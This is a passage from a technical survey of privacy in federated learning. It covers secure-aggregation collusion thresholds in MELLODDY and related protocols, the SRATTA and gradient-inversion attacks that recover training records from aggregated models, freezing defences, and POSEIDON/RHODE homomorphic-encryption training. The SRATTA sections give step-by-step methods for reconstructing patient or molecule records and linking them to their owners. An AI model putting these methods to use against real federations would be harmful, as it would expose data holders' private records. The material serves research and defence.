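The threshold does not measure how much the sum of two updates reveals. If a coalition of eight detects a molecule in that sum, the molecule belongs to one of two rivals, and general knowledge of the industry may be enough to guess which. Even the sum of all ten updates can reveal that some company used a molecule. In *Privacy @ MELLODDY*, a post on the project's website, Pejó, Remeli and Ács say the main privacy objective is to prevent a molecule from being attributed to one company. Masks serve that objective, but they can't prevent the discovery that any participant at all had used a molecule,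 a risk that the project's own table also gives the top severity rating. The later SRATTA attack recovered whole training records from aggregated models.

Adding noise for differential privacy could have reduced this leakage, but Pejo and colleagues found that it made the predictions intolerably worse. Setting a threshold on the model's parameters weakened their attacks with less loss of accuracy, but it gave no formal guarantee.

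Masks also don't protect a company that joins or leaves partway through. If C left the three-company federation and A and B repeated the round from the same starting weights and data, the total would fall from 12 to 6 and reveal C's update of 6. In practice the model and the data change between rounds, so an attacker would instead compare membership tests from before and after the departure. If a molecule was detectable only while a certain company took part, it probably belonged to that company. Oldenhof and colleagues suggest a contract that allows companies to join or leave only in groups.

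### Audits and the passive adversary

This assumes that everyone follows the protocol. Oldenhof and colleagues argue that a company has little reason to sabotage the training, because manipulated data would harm its own model more than the others'. That reasoning doesn't apply to the server's operator, who has no use for the model, so trusting the server requires a different justification.

Dieckmann and Göller's *IT security of the MELLODDY platform* describes how a security firm, cirosec, reviewed the platform's design and code and tried to break in before each yearly run. The audit took two weeks, followed by two weeks of repairs and another week of testing. The companies then voted on whether to start, and at least six of the ten had to agree.

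In the first two years the project found faults after the audit had ended and had to change the code again. The companies' own experts reviewed these changes, and Oldenhof and colleagues report that at least three companies had to check each one. An audit of this kind can uncover software that would leak masks or data, but it can't detect whether two companies exchange their masks afterwards. The threshold of eight helps here because it doesn't depend on anyone's good behaviour outside the protocol.

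### How recovery from dropouts lowers the threshold

MELLODDY adapted its masks from two earlier designs. Gergely Ács, who worked on MELLODDY, and Claude Castelluccia proposed the first in 2011 for smart electricity meters. Researchers at Google designed the second for phones. In *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017), each pair of phones agrees on a short secret seed and expands it into a mask as long as the update. The phones don't have to exchange the masks themselves, but the secrecy is no longer perfect.

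Phones often lose their connection, and then their masks don't cancel. Suppose C disappears after A and B have prepared their messages. The server receives 20 and 25, which add up to 45, although A's and B's updates add up to 6. The difference of 39 comes from the masks 81 and 58 that A and B shared with C.

To let the server remove such leftovers, each phone splits the key behind its masks into shares and gives one to every participant. Any $t$ shares are enough to rebuild the key, but $t-1$ shares reveal nothing about it. If C drops out, the others send the server their shares of C's key, and the server works out 81 and 58.

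But C may only have been slow. If its message of 67 arrives after the server has learned its masks, the server can add 81 and 58 back, get 206 and read C's update of 6. Bonawitz and colleagues therefore have each phone add a second mask of its own and hand out shares of that as well. The other phones reveal shares of the pairwise key if a phone drops out, or shares of its own mask if it stays. They never reveal both for the same phone, so the server cannot read a late message.

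In a test with 500 phones and 100,000 values, the recovery raised the server's computation time from 2 seconds when no phones dropped out to 62 seconds when 10% did.

It also limits how much collusion the system can withstand. A server that colludes with $t$ participants has enough shares to rebuild everyone's masks, so the proof for passive adversaries covers only coalitions with fewer than $t$ participants. The useful limit is slightly lower. If as many participants drop out as the protocol allows, only $t$ updates are left in the sum, and at least two of these must belong to honest participants. The server can then collude with at most $t-2$ participants. With $d = N - t$ dropouts allowed, this makes the threshold

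$$T = N - 2 - d .$$

Each dropout that the designers plan for thus costs one colluder. For ten companies and a passive server, the choices include:

| Shares needed, $t$ | Dropouts allowed | Colluding companies tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 8 |
| 9 | 1 | 7 |
| 7 | 3 | 5 |

A server that lies needs even fewer colluders. It can tell some participants that C has dropped out and others that C is still there, to collect both kinds of share. Each of the $T$ colluders supplies both kinds and each honest participant supplies one, for a total of $N + T$ shares. Since the server needs $t$ of each kind, Bonawitz and colleagues require $2t > N + T$. With ten participants and $t = 7$, the protocol remains secure if the server colludes with up to three of them. Encryption schemes in which any $t$ of $N$ key holders can decrypt involve a similar trade-off between availability and resistance to collusion.

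MELLODDY switched the recovery off because its companies had dedicated computers that were always available, and a round without one company would have exposed that company to the comparison of totals described above. This also keeps the threshold at eight, since there are no shares to pool. However, a single missing message makes the total unreadable, so everyone has to wait or restart the round.

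### DHSA: the same threshold with one mask each

In *DHSA*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2022) want secure aggregation between organisations to tolerate as much collusion as possible, hide the total from the server and work without a trusted outsider. Like Zhao and Sun, they put the highest possible collusion threshold at $N-2$ data holders together with the server. MELLODDY's masks meet these requirements, but the number of masks per company grows with the size of the federation, whereas DHSA needs only one mask per data holder.

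It uses a generator $G$ that stretches a short random seed into a long mask. Unusually, adding two masks gives almost the same result as generating one mask from the sum of their seeds. A toy version, far too simple to be secure, multiplies the seed by 7 and wraps around at 100. If A, B and C pick the seeds 3, 5 and 9, their masks are 21, 35 and 63. They add these to their updates of 2, 4 and 6 and send 23, 39 and 69. The server adds the messages and gets 131, which wraps around to 31. The seeds add up to 17, and 7 × 17 = 119 wraps around to 19, so anyone who knows the sum of the seeds can subtract 19 from 31 to get the total of the updates, 12.

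The data holders must therefore learn the sum of the seeds without revealing the seeds. They use homomorphic encryption in which each holder has its own key and decryption requires every key. This is slow, but a seed is much shorter than an update, and one run can prepare the seeds for several rounds of training. The real generator rounds its output, which makes it hard to reverse but means that adding two masks can make each value off by one. These errors matter little because the values are already rounded and scaled, and accuracy stayed close to that of training without encryption.

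Liu and colleagues measured a speedup of up to 20 times for DHSA over BatchCrypt, with about 1.5 times the traffic of unprotected training. DHSA also raises the threshold for coalitions that include the server from zero in BatchCrypt to $N-2$.

### What later consortia disclose

Several groups of drug companies have followed MELLODDY. *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* (Amsen, 2026) describes three. Through TuneLab, Eli Lilly gives other companies access to its models, and in return they let Lilly train the models on their data. More than 600 companies applied, and about 50 had been accepted by April 2026. FAITE, a pilot with five companies, focuses on antibodies and other biological drugs. In the AI Structural Biology Network, companies train OpenFold3, a public model that predicts how proteins and small molecules fit together.

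Amsen also reports that Andrew Buchanan, a former AstraZeneca scientist, complained that companies contributing a lot of data to MELLODDY gained less than those contributing little. Masks make this imbalance harder to correct. The usual ways of measuring a participant's contribution require access to its data or gradients, as Oldenhof and colleagues point out, and the masks are meant to hide these. A consortium that wants to pay its members by contribution therefore has a reason to weaken the protection, unless it can compute the payments privately.

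On confidentiality, Amsen's account gives only the basic principle that companies share updates and keep their data. Apheris, the company that ran the OpenFold3 project, gives a technical account in *A new operational standard for industrial federation*. AbbVie, Johnson & Johnson, Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb and Takeda each contributed several thousand protein structures and returned updates of about 2 gigabytes. The document states that the system combined the updates "in a privacy-preserving manner", but not whether the server could read them individually or what would happen if it colluded with a participant. With five companies, the protection could range from none against the server to a collusion threshold of three companies and the server together. By November 2026 Apheris was also inviting companies to join networks for antibodies, virtual cells and patient data.

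## SRATTA: recovering training records from aggregated models

BatchCrypt and MELLODDY hide individual updates but give every data holder the exact total in every round. For one common kind of neural network, that total can contain complete training records. In *SRATTA*, Marchand, Loeb and colleagues (2023) at the drug-discovery company Owkin demonstrated this with an attack that needs only the aggregated models. They recovered between 28% and 59% of the records of five simulated data holders and could often tell which records came from the same holder.

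### Why an update can contain a whole record

A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. In a fully connected layer, each neuron multiplies each feature of a record by its own weight, sums the results and adds a number called the bias. A common rule called ReLU then turns negative results into zero. A record with a positive result activates the neuron, and only records that activate a neuron can change its weights during training.

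Suppose a hospital records each patient's number of admissions in the past year and number of medicines, and one patient's record is (2, 5). A neuron with weights of 0.4 and 0.1 and a bias of 0.2 computes 0.4 × 2 + 0.1 × 5 + 0.2 = 1.5, so the record activates it. If the model's error grows by 0.3 for each unit of the neuron's output, the gradient is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 for the first weight and 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 for the second. The gradient for the bias is 0.3 because the bias isn't multiplied by a feature. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights change by −0.06 and −0.15 and the bias by −0.03. Dividing the weight changes by the bias change recovers the patient's record, (2, 5).

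Averaging with four other hospitals doesn't hide it if none of their records activates this neuron. The average changes are a fifth as large (−0.012, −0.03 and −0.006), but the ratios are still 2 and 5.

The record is safer when others activate the same neuron. If the records $x_1, \dots, x_m$ activate it, its weights $W$ and bias $b$ change by

$$\Delta W = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \lambda_i x_i, \qquad \Delta b = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \lambda_i ,$$

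where $\lambda_i$ measures how strongly record $i$ pulls on the neuron. In the example, $\lambda_1$ is −0.03. If a second hospital has a patient with the record (4, 1) and $\lambda_2$ is −0.01, the total changes are −0.10 and −0.16 for the weights and −0.04 for the bias. The ratios are now 2.5 and 4, a blend of the two patients. Since nobody has 2.5 admissions, an attacker can tell that this isn't a real record.

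### Gradient inversion

Phong, Aono and colleagues had pointed out the ratio by 2017, but a different method, gradient inversion, made the danger widely known. In *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019), Ligeng Zhu, Zhijian Liu and Song Han started from a random image and label and computed the gradient that this guess would have produced. They then adjusted the guess until its gradient resembled the one that a participant had shared. With $g$ as the shared gradient, $L$ as the model's error and $d$ as a measure of distance, they looked for

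$$\arg\min_{x,\,y}\; d\big(\nabla L(x,y),\, g\big).$$

The result is approximate and gets worse as the batch (the set of records behind one gradient) gets larger. The survey *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (2024) reports that early attacks weakened with batches of more than eight images, and that a later one could handle 48. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) lists extensions to text and to leakage that builds up over several rounds.

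Most of these attacks need one participant's own gradient, which secure aggregation hides. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) describes two expected benefits of secure aggregation. Adding many updates together should obscure the traces of any single record, and if a record were still recovered, nobody should be able to tell which participant it came from. The second was MELLODDY's main privacy objective.

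### How SRATTA works

SRATTA assumes a weak attacker that follows the protocol, has no accomplice and sees only the aggregated model after each round. The attacker also knows what kind of data each feature contains, for example that its values are always 0 or 1. Any data holder could be this attacker, and so could the server if the protocol shows it the aggregated model. SRATTA also assumes that secure aggregation works perfectly, so the attack does not rely on a flaw in the cryptography.

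The attacker first compares the models from consecutive rounds. For every neuron in the first layer, it divides the change in the weights by the change in the bias and keeps the result if it looks like a real record. For images, for example, pixel values must be multiples of 1/255. This recovers every record that was the only one to activate some neuron in some round, exact up to rounding error. A blend of records could pass the test by chance, but none did in the experiments.

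Next, the attacker tries to explain the changes in neurons that several records activated, using records it has already recovered. In the example, it would find that −0.03 times (2, 5) plus −0.01 times (4, 1) gives exactly the observed changes. With two features, many other combinations would also fit, but the real datasets had at least 180 features, and SRATTA considers only groups of up to 20 records. It builds each group by repeatedly adding the record that best matches the part of the change the group doesn't yet explain.

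The last step links records from the same data holder, which no earlier attack on secure aggregation had done under comparable assumptions. It works because every data holder starts the round with the same weights, which the attacker knows, and then takes several training steps on its own. In a data holder's copy of the model, a neuron keeps its starting weights until one of that holder's records activates it, so the first record that activates it must do so at those weights.

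Suppose records P, Q and R all changed a neuron, but only P activates it at the starting weights. Q and R can have activated it only after training on P changed the weights, which happened only in the copy of the model at P's hospital. All three records must therefore belong to that hospital. If two records activate the neuron at the start and the attacker has already linked them as coming from the same hospital, the other records that changed the neuron must come from that hospital too. The groups of linked records grow as the attacker repeats this for more neurons and training rounds.

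This argument requires that no two data holders have the same record, but their records can be similar. Marchand and colleagues compared SRATTA with grouping the recovered records by similarity, which worked when the data holders had very different records but failed when they had similar ones. SRATTA worked reasonably well in both cases.

The attack groups records by owner but doesn't identify the owners. Recognising one record is enough to identify the owner of its whole group, so a drug company that recognises a molecule as a rival's could attribute every linked molecule to that rival. In a federation of two, a data holder doesn't need the linking step, because every recovered record that isn't its own must be the other's.

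### How much it recovered

The experiments had five data holders with 100 records each. In each of 20 rounds, every data holder took five training steps on batches of eight records. The first layer had 1,000 neurons. The attacker observed 20 complete training runs with different learning rates, since a team would normally try several to find the best one. This gave the attacker 400,000 ratios to search for the 500 records.

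| Dataset | Records recovered | Recovered and linked to at least one other |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of objects and animals | 58.5% | 51.4% |
| DNA sequences | 51.6% | 3.1% |
| Clothing images | 47.6% | 28.5% |
| Breast cancer patients | 27.9% | 19.9% |

The five largest groups of photographs contained about 51 records on average, half of a data holder's collection. The attacker recovered half of the DNA sequences but could link hardly any of them.

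The breast cancer data are closest to a real federation of hospitals. Each record combined 39 clinical features, mostly zeros and ones, with 256 numbers summarising a microscope image of the tumour. The attacker needed to recognise only the zeros and ones, and got the other numbers from the ratio too.

The experiments were small, and the attack weakens under heavier training. Marchand and colleagues varied the batch size from 1 to 32 and the number of local steps from 1 to 20 on the clothing images. Larger values made recovery considerably worse, although the attack still recovered more than 10% of the records. More neurons, more rounds and more training runs all helped the attacker. If a data holder had a million records, the attack would presumably recover a far smaller share of them, but the experiments don't show how small.

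The first layer must also be fully connected. Such networks are common for tabular data, but most image models begin with convolutional layers, which pass small filters over the image. Marchand and colleagues think the attack could be extended to these models by targeting a later fully connected layer. The attacker would then recover the network's internal representation of an image, and would need a way to recognise genuine representations.

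### Freezing neurons that too few records activate

A data holder can block the attack on its own. During local training, it counts how many of its records activate each neuron. If the count is at or below a threshold, it resets that neuron to its starting weights before sending the update. The other data holders can still train the neuron in the same round.

| Dataset | Recovered, threshold 1 | Recovered, threshold 4 | Neurons frozen, threshold 4 | Accuracy without and with threshold 4 |
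|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 0.2% | 0% | 18.0% | 26.1%, 27.4% |
| DNA sequences | 3.5% | 0% | 3.8% | 92.9%, 93.2% |
| Clothing images | 0.9% | 0% | 14.9% | 73.2%, 73.1% |
| Breast cancer patients | 5.1% | 0% | 25.7% | 66.0%, 65.8% |

With a threshold of 1, the attack still recovered some records because a single record can dominate a neuron that others activate only weakly. To prevent this, a variant freezes a neuron when one record accounts for at least 99% of its change. The variant also reduced recovery to zero on all four datasets and froze fewer neurons, 14.7% instead of 25.7% in the cancer patient data.

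The differences in accuracy are smaller than the variation between repeated experiments. The photograph classifier was right only about a quarter of the time, though, so its results are weak evidence of how freezing would affect a good model. Marchand and colleagues do not prove that the defence is secure, and they acknowledge that it could harm accuracy for unusual records. The record of a patient with a rare condition is more likely to be the only one that activates a neuron, so the model may learn less from the patients for whom a hospital joined the federation.

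Cryptography can enforce a similar rule. In *Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), the server learns an entry of the total only if at least $t$ honest participants contributed to it, even if the server colludes with some of the other participants. But the server also learns which entries of each participant's update are non-zero, which MELLODDY's masks concealed. The positions of these entries can reveal private information. In McMahan and colleagues' example, they reveal which words a user typed.

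### Stronger attacks and more resistant models

Since 2023, attacks on fully connected layers have become much stronger. *SPEAR* (2024) was the first to show that a passive attacker can recover complete batches exactly, without needing a neuron that only one record activates. Each record leaves about half of the neurons inactive, so the correct split of the gradient into contributions from individual records contains unusually many zeros. *SPEAR* searched for this split, but the search took exponentially longer as batches grew, and 24 records were already too many.

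*SPEAR++* (2025) replaced the search with a much faster one. With 4,000 neurons in the layer, it recovered every test batch of 150 photographs, and with a different search setting it recovered 77% of batches of 210. After many local training steps, it still recovered good copies of 92% of the batches of 150.

These experiments used one participant's update, which secure aggregation would have hidden from the attacker. But if five data holders each take a single training step on 30 records, the sum of their gradients equals the gradient of one batch of 150. The mathematics of *SPEAR++* should apply to that sum too, although the attacker wouldn't learn who owned which record. Freezing probably wouldn't help either, since around 75 of the 150 records would activate each neuron, far above a threshold of 4.

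Wang, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Secure Aggregation*, dismiss passive attacks on aggregated gradients as relying on impractical assumptions, such as fully connected networks. This objection is fair for photographs but weaker for federations of hospitals or drug companies, which often train on tables of patient data or molecular fingerprints.

Recent evidence for images is reassuring. In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) tested five modern image classifiers under conditions that favoured the attacker, with one image per batch and a known label. The attacks recovered a partly recognisable picture from only one classifier, Swin-T, and noise or faint traces of colour from the others. Three object-detection models also resisted the attacks when trained in the usual way. However, small design choices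 mattered a great deal, and reordering the operations inside one network was enough to make it vulnerable.

Most of the team work at Scaleout Systems, a company that develops federated-learning software, but they took care to make their attack stronger than earlier ones. They exclude attackers who already have a model of what the images look like, and they leave open whether the results apply to other kinds of data.

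That gap matters for the case that Valadi and colleagues give as motivation for their work. Two Swedish healthcare providers had used federated learning to try to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. The Swedish privacy regulator concluded that the local models might expose patient data through gradient inversion, and the project was not extended. Valadi and colleagues regard this as a warning against exaggerated fears. However, the project used tabular data, and for such data the concern raised by the SRATTA experiments outweighs the reassurance from the image experiments.

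Raggio, Bucher and colleagues (2026), in *Security Analysis of a Federated Learning Framework for Medical Image-to-Image Translation*, attacked a model that turns brain MRI scans into synthetic CT scans. The model was trained at four centres on data from 79 patients. Inversion recovered only the coarse shape of the head, even from a single centre's gradient for a single image slice. The reconstructions scored 0.16 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical.

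Raggio and colleagues also ran a membership test, in which the same attacker compared known scans with each centre's update to infer whether the scans had been used in training. This simpler attack was far more successful, scoring between 0.92 and 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With secure aggregation, the scores fell to between 0.23 and 0.56, which they describe as near random. The lowest score is a little odd for a near-random result, since an attacker who reversed every answer would have scored 0.77.

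Their test needs individual updates, so its failure doesn't show that the total is safe. Mitrovska, Safari and colleagues (2024), in *Secure federated learning for Alzheimer's disease detection*, also found that secure aggregation defeated a membership test aimed at one data holder. They add that secure aggregation shouldn't hinder an attacker who only wants to know whether anyone in the federation used a scan. *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026), which presents a system for hospitals' recordings of brain activity, accordingly claims no protection against inference from the final global model.

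Attackers who break the protocol can do more. In Pasquini and colleagues' attack, the server sends the real model to one target participant and a doctored model to the rest, whose gradients are then zero. The total is therefore the target's update, however many participants there are. Wang and colleagues recovered the labels of every participant's training data with 100% accuracy by changing a single layer. Both attacks require the server to send different models to different participants, so participants can detect them by comparing the models they received.

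That check doesn't cover every active attack. *Cutting Through Privacy* (2025) describes a server that manipulates the model's parameters and, given enough rounds, could recover all the records despite secure aggregation, though it might not be able to tell whose they are. In *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside* (2025), the attacker is a data holder that manipulates its own gradients to reconstruct the others' data. *FedCVESA* (2026) uses control over the training to make the global model memorise records for later extraction.

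### Why a collusion threshold does not help

SRATTA uses only the aggregated models, so nothing it recovers violates input privacy. The attacker is a single participant acting alone, so a protocol that tolerates eight colluding companies gives no more protection against the attack than one that tolerates none.

Collusion can still make the leak worse. In the earlier example, the records (2, 5) and (4, 1) from two hospitals activated the same neuron and were blended. The second hospital can subtract its own contribution of −0.04, −0.01 and −0.01 from the total changes of −0.10, −0.16 and −0.04, which leaves −0.06, −0.15 and −0.03. Dividing the first two by the third gives (2, 5), the first hospital's record. If a third hospital's records were also in the blend, the second would need that hospital's help to remove them. Each additional colluder lets the group remove more records from the total,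 leaving fewer to obscure those of the honest hospitals.

Freezing protects better against a coalition, because each data holder counts only its own records. Even after the coalition subtracts everything it knows, any contribution an honest data holder makes to a neuron comes from at least five records. Adding noise for differential privacy also limits what the total reveals.

Another option is to keep the global model encrypted until training ends, so that the data holders have no consecutive models to compare.

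## POSEIDON and RHODE: training with every gradient and weight encrypted

POSEIDON (Sav, Pyrgelis and colleagues, 2020) was the first system to train neural networks among any number of organisations while keeping every local gradient and every version of the global model encrypted throughout training. The trained model can also make predictions while still encrypted. RHODE, from an overlapping team that Sav also led, extends the approach to recurrent neural networks, which learn from sequences.

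In BatchCrypt and MELLODDY, the data holders computed their gradients unencrypted, so the encryption only had to support addition. In POSEIDON, a hospital trains a model that stays encrypted and that it can't read. The encryption must therefore support multiplication as well, which makes training much slower, but nobody sees a local gradient, including the hospital that computed it.

Two earlier systems did this for simpler models. Helen combined Paillier encryption, which BatchCrypt also uses, with other cryptographic protocols to train linear models, whose predictions are weighted sums of a record's features. SPINDLE used a newer kind of encryption that should also withstand quantum computers. It trained generalised linear models, such as logistic regression, which pass the weighted sum through a fixed function. A neural network repeats such steps through several layers, so it needs many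 more multiplications in a row. POSEIDON builds on SPINDLE and mainly adds ways to do those multiplications efficiently.

### Splitting the key

Both systems use a multiparty version of the CKKS homomorphic encryption scheme. Each data holder generates its own secret key. The federation's secret key is the sum of these keys, but nobody ever adds them up. The holders can still produce a common public key that anyone can use to encrypt data.

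Suppose hospitals A, B and C pick the secret keys 12, 45 and 81, and all arithmetic wraps around at 100. The joint key would be 38. The hospitals agree on a public random number, 7. Each multiplies its secret key by −7 and publishes the result, which is 16 for A, 85 for B and 33 for C. These add up to 34, and the public key is the pair (34, 7).

To encrypt the number 12, a hospital picks a random number, say 3, multiplies both parts of the public key by it, and adds 12 to the first result. This gives the ciphertext (14, 21). Anyone who knew the joint key, 38, could decrypt it by computing 14 + 38 × 21, which wraps around to 12. Nobody knows the joint key, so each hospital multiplies 21 by its own key to get its partial decryption.

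| Hospital | Secret key | Partial decryption |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 52 |
| B | 45 | 45 |
| C | 81 | 1 |

The partial decryptions add up to 98, and 14 + 98 wraps around to 12.

If A and B collude, they can add their partial decryptions, 52 and 45, to 14 and get 11 modulo 100. The message is 11 plus C's partial decryption, which could be any number from 0 to 99, so the message could be too. The colluders' keys sum to 57, but without C's key they don't know the joint key either. The same holds for nine colluders out of ten.

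In this toy version, C's published number would give its key away, because anyone could undo the multiplication by 7. The real scheme prevents this by adding small random errors $e_i$ to what the holders publish, and by replacing single numbers with polynomials that have thousands of coefficients. With $s_i$ as holder $i$'s secret key and $a$ as the public random value, the first part of the public key is

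$$b = -a\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i + \sum_{i=1}^{N} e_i ,$$

and a ciphertext $(c_0, c_1)$ of the message $m$ decrypts as

$$m \approx c_0 + c_1 \sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i .$$

Finding a key from the published values means solving the ring learning with errors problem, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that, even on a quantum computer. The errors make the decrypted numbers slightly inexact, which matters little in machine learning. Partial decryptions also need added noise, since they could otherwise leak information about the key shares.

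### Computing, refreshing and handing over a result

Adding two ciphertexts part by part adds the messages. Multiplying both parts by a known number multiplies the message by that number, so tripling (14, 21) gives (42, 63), which decrypts to 36. To multiply two encrypted numbers, a holder also needs special public keys, which all the holders generate together before training. In a POSEIDON test with ten holders, this preparation took 18 seconds and 3.8 gigabytes of traffic.

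One ciphertext can hold thousands of numbers (4,096 in the smaller of POSEIDON's two settings), and a single operation applies to all of them at once. But moving numbers to different positions inside a ciphertext is slow, so POSEIDON stores one layer's weights row by row and the next layer's column by column. The results of one layer then already line up with the weights of the next.

Each multiplication uses up one of a ciphertext's levels. A fresh ciphertext had six levels in POSEIDON's tests and nine in RHODE's. When they run out, the holders have to refresh the ciphertext, which cryptographers call bootstrapping. One computer can do this alone, but Sav and colleagues describe their collective method as several orders of magnitude faster:

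1. Each holder adds a secret random mask to its partial decryption.
2. The holders combine these, which reveals the message plus all the masks.
3. Together they encrypt this masked number afresh and subtract the masks under encryption.

If the masks in the example are 30, 50 and 64, everyone sees 56, which is 12 + 30 + 50 + 64 after wrapping around. A and B can remove their own masks and get 76, but C's mask still hides the message. After the third step, the hospitals have a new ciphertext of 12 with all its levels restored. With ten parties, a refresh took 0.09 seconds and used 6.5 megabytes of traffic.

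A similar operation, the collective key switch, delivers a prediction to a querier. Each holder combines its partial decryption with fresh encryption under the querier's public key. Together, these contributions re-encrypt the prediction so that only the querier can decrypt it, without revealing it to anyone in the process.

### POSEIDON's threat model and promises

POSEIDON assumes that the parties are passive and that up to $N-1$ of them may pool their inputs and everything they observe. The parties hold the data and form a tree. The party at the root, $P_1$, combines the gradients, so there is no separate aggregator. $P_1$ may be one of the colluding parties.

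Sav and colleagues define two properties that must hold during both training and prediction:

- Data confidentiality means that no party learns more about an honest party's data than it can deduce from its own. A querier may also use the prediction it receives.
- Model confidentiality means that no party learns more about the trained weights than it can deduce from its own data or, for a querier, from its query and the prediction.

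Both are stricter than input privacy for ordinary secure aggregation, because the simulator in POSEIDON's proof for the training phase isn't given the average. The simulator replaces every ciphertext with a random one, and the coalition can't distinguish the two because it lacks the last key share. The holders also re-randomise each ciphertext before sending it, so comparing two consecutive messages doesn't help the coalition.

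### One training round

POSEIDON takes its division into four phases from SPINDLE. The first happens once, and the other three repeat in every round.

| Phase | What happens | What a data holder can read |
|---|---|---|
| PREPARE | The holders agree on the network and the number of rounds, generate the keys and bring their data to a common scale. $P_1$ picks random starting weights and encrypts them. | Its own data and the agreed settings; $P_1$ also knows the starting weights |
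| MAP | $P_1$ sends the encrypted weights to everyone. Each holder uses its own records to compute an encrypted local gradient. | Its own data |
| COMBINE | The holders pass their encrypted gradients up the tree and add them on the way. | Nothing new |
| REDUCE | $P_1$ averages the gradients and updates the weights under encryption. All the holders then help to refresh the weights. | Nothing new |

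The data holders need joint statistics to bring their data to a common scale, and they compute these under encryption too. *Bridging Local and Federated Data Normalization in Federated Learning* (2025) uses the same kind of multiparty encryption for this step.

The MAP phase is the hardest. The hospital can read that the patient in the SRATTA example has 2 admissions and 5 medicines, but it can't read the weights or bias of the neuron that processes them. If the weights are 0.4 and 0.1 and the bias is 0.2, the hospital multiplies the encrypted 0.4 by 2 and the encrypted 0.1 by 5, then adds the results and the encrypted bias to get an encryption of 1.5.

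The usual next step, ReLU, depends on whether the result is negative. The hospital can't tell because the result is encrypted, and the encryption supports only addition and multiplication. POSEIDON therefore replaces ReLU with the smooth curve $\ln(1+e^x)$ and approximates that curve with a polynomial, which uses only those two operations. In the tests, the polynomials typically went up to $x^3$.

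Such a polynomial fits only within a chosen interval and can be very inaccurate outside it. The common scale and carefully chosen starting weights help keep the values inside. Image networks have a similar difficulty with max pooling, which keeps the largest of several neighbouring values. POSEIDON uses their average instead, because approximating the maximum took six times as long and was less precise.

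### RHODE: recurrent networks and clipped gradients

A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time, combining each new input with a hidden state, a list of numbers that carries information forward from earlier steps. The same weights apply at every step, so small effects can compound. If each step multiplies a gradient by 1.5, for example, 20 steps multiply it by more than 3,000. Gradients that grow this way are called exploding gradients, and they can ruin training.

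The usual remedy is to clip each gradient value $x$ to a range from $-m$ to $m$. That again requires a comparison, so RHODE uses smooth curves that behave almost like clipping. One of them is

$$\mathrm{TanhClip}(x, m) = m \tanh\!\left(\frac{x}{m}\right),$$

which stays close to $x$ for small values and levels off near $-m$ and $m$. Sav and colleagues used a related curve, SoftClip, in their experiments. They set $m$ to 5 and approximated the curve between −60 and 60 with a polynomial of degree 7. The root of the tree applies it to the combined gradient, still under encryption.

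A higher degree gives a closer fit but uses more levels. Over a range from −30 to 30, the average error of SoftClip was about 0.7 with degree 5 and 0.09 with degree 15. The holders must also choose the range without seeing each other's data. The RHODE paper suggests using artificial data or summary statistics, but acknowledges that the choice is difficult.

RHODE also packs its data so that it can process a whole batch together, while POSEIDON processes one record at a time. For 256 sequences of four steps each, Sav and colleagues count 12 refreshes with RHODE and 1,024 with POSEIDON. They estimate that POSEIDON would take 25 to 32 times as long to train such a network.

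The threat model counts the querier among the possible colluders, which matters because only the querier sees predictions in readable form. With five hospitals and an outside clinic as the querier, three hospitals could collude with the clinic. Four hospitals could also collude, and one of them could be the querier.

### Keeping the model encrypted or decrypting it

After training, RHODE's data holders can keep the model encrypted. A querier then encrypts its data with the collective public key, a data holder computes the prediction, and all the holders jointly switch the result to the querier's key. The holders can instead decrypt the model together and give it to all the holders or to an outsider. The querier's data and prediction still stay encrypted, but anyone who receives the model can study its weights.

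As long as the model stays encrypted, four colluding hospitals out of five learn nothing from the training about the fifth's data. If the fifth helps decrypt the model, the other four may again be able to isolate its contribution by subtracting their own. This is why, as *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Homomorphic Adversarial Networks* (2024) notes, schemes with separate keys typically withstand only $N-2$ colluders.

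After a single round of training, the subtraction would work directly. If $P_1$ is one of the four, they know the starting weights and can compute their own gradients, so they can work out the fifth hospital's gradient from the decrypted model.

After many rounds it is much harder. The four hospitals can't read the models from the rounds in between, so they don't even know their own later gradients. *Combining Homomorphic Encryption and Differential Privacy in Federated Learning for Model Inspection* (Yıldırım, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about a similar design. SRATTA would also have little to use, because it compares the models from consecutive rounds and the coalition has, at best, the starting and final weights.

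The coalition can still test guesses about the fifth hospital's data. It can add a guess to the other four hospitals' data, train a model without encryption and compare it with the decrypted one. Yıldırım and colleagues measure privacy with a similar test, in which an attacker who knows everyone else's data must decide which of two datasets the last participant used. Collective decryption therefore weakens the guarantee from colluders learning nothing about the honest holder's data to their learning only what the final model implies about it. That could still be a lot if $N-1$ colluders know all the other data.

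The holders can use the encrypted model for a year, say, before deciding whether to decrypt it, but once they decrypt it they can't make it confidential again.

### How long training takes

Sav and colleagues ran POSEIDON on ten servers. The table compares its accuracy with that of a network trained without encryption on the data holders' pooled data, and with the average accuracy the data holders reached by training alone. Times marked with an asterisk are extrapolated.

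| Data | Parties | Training time | POSEIDON | Pooled, unencrypted | One holder alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer samples | 10 | 1.5 minutes | 96.9% | 97.8% | 93.9% |
| Epileptic seizures | 10 | 14 minutes | 90.4% | 93.6% | 89.9% |
| Credit-card defaults | 10 | 9 minutes | 80.2% | 81.4% | 79.6% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 10 | 1.4 hours | 89.9% | 92.1% | 87.8% |
| House numbers | 50 | 61 hours* | 67.8% | 68.4% | 35.1% |
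| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 50 | 175 hours* | 51.8% | 54.6% | 26.8% |
| Objects in 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 50 | 1,404 hours* | 41.1% | 43.6% | 8.2% |

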